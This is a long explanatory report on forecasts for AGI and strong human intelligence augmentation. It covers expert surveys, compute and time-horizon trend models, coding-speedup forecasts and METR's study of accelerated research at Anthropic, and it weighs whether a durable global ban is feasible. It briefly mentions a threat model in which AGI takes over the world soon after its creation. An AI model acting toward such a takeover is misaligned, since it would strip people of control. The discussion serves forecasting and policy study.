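# When AGI and human intelligence augmentation could arrive, and whether a global ban could durably stop either

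## The two technologies and the claim about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Human intelligence augmentation (augmentation) means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means, such as choosing embryos for their genes or implanting electrodes in the brain. Some people believe both technologies will arrive around the 2060s or 2070s, or later, and that only a worldwide totalitarian ban could prevent them. Since they also doubt that anyone could impose such a ban, they think both are more or less certain to arrive eventually.

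### AGI and superintelligence

Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines AGI as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI is a research organisation that wants AI development halted. The philosopher David Chalmers used three levels in *The Singularity* (2010): "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine at the lowest level could still be worse at engineering than a competent engineer,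 and would then fall short of AGI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI and writes online as tsvibt, uses a much stricter definition in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026). He reserves the term "actual" AGI for a system that has fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to work out what it was never taught) and can use the advantages of being software to improve itself repeatedly. He thinks such a system would probably take over the world soon after its creation. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the technology could give dates many years apart if one uses Chalmers's average-human standard and the other uses Benson-Tilsen's definition.

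The step from AGI to superintelligence rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Chalmers identified the weak point as the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent gain in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain levels off at little more than 20 percent and there is no intelligence explosion.

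### Weak and strong augmentation

The claim about the 2060s concerns changes to the person, but engineers often use "intelligence augmentation" for tools that help a person with a task without changing the person's own ability. IEEE's *Intelligence Augmentation* applies the term to recommendation systems, wearable devices and AI copilots. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had similar tools in mind in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

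The size of the change matters a great deal. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. In *FAQ: Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation, medium if it adds between 1 and 2.5, and strong if it adds more. He admits the cut-offs are arbitrary. Good sleep, iodised salt and removing lead from drinking water are all weak methods. So is embryo selection, in which parents undergoing IVF choose which embryo to implant by its predicted traits. He counts it as the first weak method of its kind and says it still adds less than half a standard deviation on average.

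If embryo selection counts as augmentation, then augmentation has already arrived, and a date in the 2060s makes sense only for strong augmentation. But even a gain of 2.5 standard deviations would raise an average child's IQ only to about 137, a level that roughly one person in 160 reaches today. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen set a much higher standard of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach under a normal distribution. A workable standard between these two is that strong augmentation yields many people at or above the level of today's most able.

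Weak methods can still increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, because a small shift of the whole IQ curve has a large effect at its top end. Benson-Tilsen supposes that a random tenth of the population gains half a standard deviation in IQ. An IQ of 160 or more then becomes about seven times as common in that group and about 1.6 times as common in the whole population. He estimates very roughly that a weak method needs a hundred times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect at the top.

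His preferred route to strong augmentation combines in vitro gametogenesis (IVG) with either repeated rounds of genetic selection or germline editing. IVG makes eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change.

### Why people discuss the two together

Either technology would produce minds more able than any alive now. Vinge listed four ways that could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Chalmers also treated brain enhancement as a path to greater-than-human intelligence, since enhanced people might find further enhancements that nobody today could. But he suspected it would be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose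 limits.

Some people who fear AGI make a more practical link between the two technologies. Benson-Tilsen moved from trying to make AI safe to promoting augmentation, and he wants AGI banned and augmentation sped up. He thinks people now alive can't align a superintelligence, or get it to pursue what people actually want, in the time available, and that they lack insight more than money. On this view, halting AI would give them more time but wouldn't produce anyone able to solve the problem. People of much higher ability might solve it or, as he also suggests, work out how to keep a stronger ban on AGI in force. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) describes his ideal future, in which some of the augmented children have "quashed the threat of advanced AI".

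In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he said that augmentation probably lowers the risk from AGI, and called for counterarguments. Beren (2025) gave one that same month in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, arguing that the plan amounts to creating a successor species of enhanced humans, and that making that go well looks harder than aligning AI. The disagreement matters for the prospects of a ban, whoever is right, because some of the people most eager to ban AGI would resist a ban on augmentation.

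### The claim and who holds it

Set out in full, the claim has three parts:

- **Dates.** AGI and strong augmentation both arrive around the 2060s or 2070s, or later.
- **Inevitability.** Both arrive eventually unless a global totalitarian prohibition stops them.
- **No such ban.** A global totalitarian prohibition is implausible.

No well-known author appears to defend all three parts of this position, and people who hold one part often reject another.

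The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes nearest to the claim on inevitability. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for people to give up dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he wrote that stopping them was "not feasible, at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". He reasoned that many separate projects feed the technologies, so there is no centre to shut down, and that a ban would drive the work underground to the least responsible people. Yet by Chalmers's account Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, a generation before the 2060s. He was also writing about abandoning whole fields of science, and applying his conclusion to a ban on AGI alone requires a further argument.

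Vinge went further than Kurzweil and made no exception for tyranny. If superhuman intelligence is possible, he wrote, it will come even if every government on Earth is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance brings such a great economic, military and even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also gave earlier dates than Kurzweil, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, claims that a prohibition would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but leaves the argument for that to a separate essay. *The Case for Enhancing People*, in The New Atlantis, makes the bluntest claim about augmentation alone, that "whatever we think about them, enhancements are going to happen."

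The physicist Stephen Hsu's 2015 *Nautilus* essay, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, is the best match for the claim's dates. Hsu cited a poll in which experts expected machines to reach human-level ability around 2050 and superhuman ability less than 30 years later, though he thought such confidence was probably inflated. He also expected the genetic engineering of human intelligence to have begun by 2050. Children born then would be starting their careers around the 2070s, which is about the claim's date for augmentation. Hsu wrote that the two threads would "inevitably intersect", but he did not discuss prohibition in the essay.

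The claim depends heavily on the word "totalitarian", which describes a state that tolerates no independent power and seeks to watch and control all of social life. Strict enforcement of one law falls far short of that. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that most such regimes have lasted only a few decades, so a ban that depended on one might not outlive it. There may also be other ways to stop a competitive race. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could each do so in principle, none of them totalitarian by definition: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. Scher and colleagues, who want the United States and China to lead a coalition against superintelligence, concede that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the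 present course opens more.

### Pauses, bans and durable bans

A ban prohibits work indefinitely, whereas a pause stops it for months or a few years and then lets it resume. A ban may still include a condition for lifting it. In late 2025, for example, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A durable ban is one that prevents the technology for many decades.

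How long a ban lasts depends on who takes part as well as on how long it is meant to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They want a global halt that could run for decades, until the risks are under control.

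Only a durable ban would count against the inevitability claim, and even that could not refute it outright, because "eventually" has no deadline. If a ban has lasted sixty years, someone who believes in eventual arrival can still say it will fail in the sixty-first. But people can estimate a ban's annual failure probability, which is the chance that a ban still in force breaks down within the next year.

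A government can also choose between banning a capability and banning only its use. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that continued research will eventually produce every important capability that technology could provide, but he added that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted targets the capability. It would halt the advance of AI before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, while leaving people free to use today's safe systems. Augmentation is harder to stop before the capability exists. According to Benson-Tilsen, the techniques for lowering a child's risk of disease are almost identical to those for raising intelligence, apart from the choice of genes. A state that wanted the medical benefits would have to let the capability develop and forbid its use for raising intelligence.

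### How to read a forecast date

A forecast given as a single year, such as 2065, usually summarizes a range of possible dates with different probabilities. The most common summary is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The event could plausibly happen before or after that year.

Suppose AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in every year in which it has not arrived yet. The chance that it is still absent after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. Benson-Tilsen works through the case of 5 percent a year. The chance of absence falls below one half within 14 years, so a forecast made in 2026 has its median around 2040. The same forecast gives about a 13 percent chance (0.95^40) that AGI will not have arrived by 2066. At 10 percent a year, the median is under seven years away, and the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2066 falls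 to about 1.5 percent.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a median of 2066 implies a yearly chance of about 1.7 percent and a 23 percent chance of AGI by 2041. Someone who expects AGI "around the 2060s" should therefore not be astonished if it arrives decades earlier. But the constant yearly chance is a simplifying assumption, and a forecaster who thinks the next ten years are decisive will spread the probability over the years very differently.

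Many published dates are less precise than this and need some interpretation. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. His median is therefore between about 2040 and 2100, with the 2060s and 2070s in the middle.

Forecasts may also be conditional. Chalmers argued that human-level AI will come within centuries "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a loss of interest and active prevention. The unconditional probability is the conditional one multiplied by the chance that the condition holds. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by some year provided nothing disrupts the work, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disruption that blocks it, the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes is also not evidence that intervention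 would fail.

Forecasts for AGI have moved much earlier since Hsu's essay. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Benson-Tilsen, who distrusts confident predictions that AGI is near, reports that people very often tell him it will come within a decade or two. Genetic augmentation cannot speed up as much because children need 15 or 20 years to grow up, so each technology needs its own date. Even if either date is wrong, whether a ban could work would remain an open question.

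## Dates for AGI from surveys of experts

In large surveys in 2016 and 2022, AI researchers on average gave even odds of human-level machines by around 2060. Later surveys give earlier dates, but experts still disagree by decades, and rewording the question can shift their answers by just as much.

### Where the 2060s came from

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) traces polls of this kind back to 1972. That year the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence, and more of them chose "over 50 years" than any nearer date. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent answered "never".

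Müller and Bostrom polled about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. To avoid loaded terms such as AGI, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine.

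The median date for even odds was 2040, largely because of one group. People who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040. The median was 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek professional association and researchers on a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. This is why Müller and Bostrom summarized the result as even odds "around 2040-2050".

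In 2013, the typical expert in this poll expected a 90 percent chance of human-level AI by 2075. The date was 2065 for the AGI conference group and 2070 for the most-cited authors. These dates are a little early as summaries, because the averages leave out the 28 people who answered "never" to the 90 percent question.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began its own series of surveys in 2016, and the date for even odds became the 2060s. It kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much higher standard, under which unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress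 in AI* (2023), the group added four more publication venues, offered each participant $50 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

Some participants instead answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the results of all three rounds:

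| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates are the years at which participants' average probability reached 50 percent, not medians of individual answers. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, then averaged the curves.

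The date researchers gave for AI doing every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The larger sample doesn't explain the change, since researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. So a person who expects AGI in the 2060s today roughly agrees with the average researcher in the summer of 2022. Even the 2047 date comes from October 2023, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites it as the latest result from a large expert survey, and contrasts it with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates are in the 2030s.

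### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute asked the panel the AGI question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

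Its definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Ability.** In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- **Cost.** Running the system costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

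Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then the date, assuming this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and a date of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert saw a one in five chance that it won't. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the overall chance for each year:

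| Year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |

The overall chance of AGI passes 50 percent about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The panel also gives a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2065 or never. Someone who expects AGI in the 2060s therefore expects it only a little later than the typical expert on this panel.

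Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximate result, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60, 80 and 100 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50, 30 and 70 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are 30, 24 and 70 percent, with a median of 30 percent. Calculating the exact median would require each expert's answers to both questions.

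A median also doesn't show how far apart the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The institute's next two rounds did not update the spring dates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, covered benefits. The spring dates predate the run of mathematical discoveries AI systems made that autumn.

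### Why the dates vary so much

The 2023 survey provides the clearest evidence that wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues gave half of the participants a probability, such as 50 percent, and asked how many years it would take to reach it. They gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task within 17 years, by 2040. The second group's answers implied the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the 17-year gap comes from the form of the question. The gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it does not explain that shift, because both surveys combined the two forms.

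A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Yet the survey's dates for the two are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. People who got the question about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates. Writers can quote either 2040 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on whether they want an early or a late date.

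Strict definitions push dates later too. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey*, "every task" is a very strict standard that includes physical as well as intellectual work. A machine that could do all of a lawyer's or a physicist's work but couldn't wire a house wouldn't meet it, though it might well be AGI in the usual sense of matching skilled humans at cognitive work. The 2026 panel's definition is closer to that sense because it leaves out physical tasks. But one occupation that AI can't do is still enough to delay the date, and a system that can do everything at six times the cost of a person doesn't count. A much weaker machine could meet the early polls' standard of doing "most human professions" at the level of "a typical human", which is one reason the 2013 dates are earlier than those of 2016.

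The 2026 panel's question also depends on a vote, so panelists were predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Experts could be slow to agree that AGI exists, or keep disagreeing about whether some occupation counts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found a worse problem in a different question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in 2030. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30, and so should someone who is 99 percent sure, so the answer is not a probability that progress will be slow. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability.

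Who replies may also skew the results. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) answered, and one reader objected that those who aren't worried about AI may never have opened it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, although AI Impacts reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. These checks compare careers and backgrounds, so they can't rule out a difference in opinion between those who replied and those who didn't. Background does matter to the answers, since in all three surveys researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

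The answers may also be weak evidence about the technology itself. Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. The 2023 survey's date and the 2026 panel's conditional median were each 24 years away at the time. The dates from 2016 and 2022 don't fit this pattern, since they were 45 and about 37 years away. But the pattern is still a reason not to treat the small difference between 2047 and 2050 as a sign that experts have become more cautious.

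### How well the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but many of the same groups have also made predictions about the past few years. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared such predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

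Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

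The forecasts were furthest off on the Millennium Prize problems, open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Researchers in the 2023 survey had thought AI would need 27 years to solve such a problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, their median answer was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

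Forecasters were more accurate in other evaluations. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

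In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from an earlier tournament on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. These results give some support to Todd's finding about the direction of the errors, but less to his ranking of the groups. In a discussion of his 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd had already dismissed the AGI dates that superforecasters gave in 2022 as weak evidence. He wrote that the dates predated ChatGPT and came from people chosen for their skill at forecasting near-term politics, who had also made very wrong forecasts about computing power.

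If these errors mean that people keep underestimating how fast AI improves, their dates for AGI are probably too late as well. The Millennium Prize forecast is especially relevant because it was long-range, and the event came about 24 years before the date for even odds. Still, one early arrival doesn't refute a forecast that spreads its probability over many years, and people remember this milestone because the miss was so large. Earlier revisions often moved dates later. Grace and colleagues found that researchers had done this for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023.

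Correcting the forecasts for past errors could also count the same error twice, because by spring 2026 the panelists had seen many of their predictions overtaken and had begun to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-point scale. These changes are small, and while the survey was open, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete were already close to overtaking the forecasts. Some further correction therefore seems right.

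The size of the adjustment depends on what will hold AGI up. Benchmarks mostly consist of problems with answers that are easy to check, but the panel's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. With the panel's unconditional median taken as 2057, 31 years from 2026, the date moves to about 2042 if all the remaining work goes twice as fast as the experts assume. If only half of the work speeds up this much, because some occupations prove much harder than mathematics or coding, the date moves to about 2049.

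## Dates for AGI from trends and models

Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by projecting the growth of a measurable quantity, such as computing power or the length of task that AI can complete. They estimate how fast the quantity is growing and how much of it AGI would need, then calculate when it would reach that level. By late 2026 these methods mostly gave earlier dates than surveys of experts, and several pointed to 2027 or 2028. The growth rate comes from data, but the level AGI would need is largely a guess because nobody has built AGI.

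### Training compute and the human brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report that used the computation done by living brains to estimate how hard advanced AI would be to build. The method became known as "biological anchors". Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method has four steps:

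1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second.
2. Use that figure to estimate the training compute that transformative AI would need, which is the total number of operations in its training.
3. Project how much training compute a leading developer could afford each year, as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow.
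4. Calculate the chance, for each year, that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The second step is the most uncertain. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP if it runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). The highest was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. If the computation developers could afford grew tenfold every two years, they would reach the highest anchor 34 years after the lowest. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave to each anchor.

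Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could soon develop the remaining capabilities. The largest training runs had also passed 10^24 FLOP by then without producing AGI, so matching the computation of a human upbringing was not sufficient.

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and relies on more direct evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that naively extrapolating recent progress implies superintelligence within a year. That is much earlier than 2050, though it isn't her median forecast.

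### Time horizons

METR's measure, the time horizon, has largely replaced brain comparisons. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A ten-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, however long the model takes.

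The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

A person works roughly 2,000 hours in a year. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, so the trend would reach a horizon of one working year in autumn 2028. If AGI needed a horizon of a hundred working years, the trend would get there in autumn 2030. Because growth is exponential, a hundredfold error in the threshold moves the date by only about two years.

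Errors in the measurements matter even less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. At the current rate, an error of 2.3 times in the horizons would move a forecast date by a little over four months.

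A change in the growth rate would have a larger effect. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier version of the data, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizable share of compute spending. No such slowdown had appeared by November 2026. If growth fell back to threefold a year, the horizon would reach a hundred working years around the start of 2035.

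All these calculations assume that some horizon on METR's tasks is enough for AGI, and it may not be. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests included some that call for judgment. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

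Performance inside AI companies also falls short of the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam compared METR-style horizons with data on real research work at OpenAI and Google, at an 80 percent success rate. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, a gap of that size would delay AGI by only about a year and a half. But Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continues, the extrapolated dates are too early by an amount that grows each year.

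### How much AI speeds up coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became well known for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. The group now forecasts three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
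- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a little stricter than AGI, which only has to match skilled humans.

The group first used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that anyone could say which horizon it required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. A speedup of 1x means that AI contributes nothing, so they assume that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs were a current speedup of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20x for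 the Automated Coder.

The speedup minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Each input is uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speedup was 1.04x, from a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought those figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4x in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had inflated the rise, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to more cautious colleagues.

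Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Inputs | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's own | May 2028 |
| 32x needed instead of 20x | September 2028 |
| 200x needed | Autumn 2029 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Present speedup of only 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

The group's full model adds the effects of AI on its own development, along with trends in computing power and the number of human researchers. It can also use growth in time horizons or in AI companies' revenue in place of the coding speedup. All three versions gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same forecaster guessed the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views.

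Each author then adjusted the model's output to reach a personal forecast for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the last column spans four decades. Lifland allowed for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of useful training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90 percent to 80 percent. Halstead worried, among other things, that AI's reliability and judgment might improve more slowly than its technical skill, limiting its usefulness.

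These are also dates for automating coding, and AGI would come later. To estimate the delay, Halstead ran simulations that capped it at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each equally likely. The model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and manufacture, so the cap stands in for it.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On November 5 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

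METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

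Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

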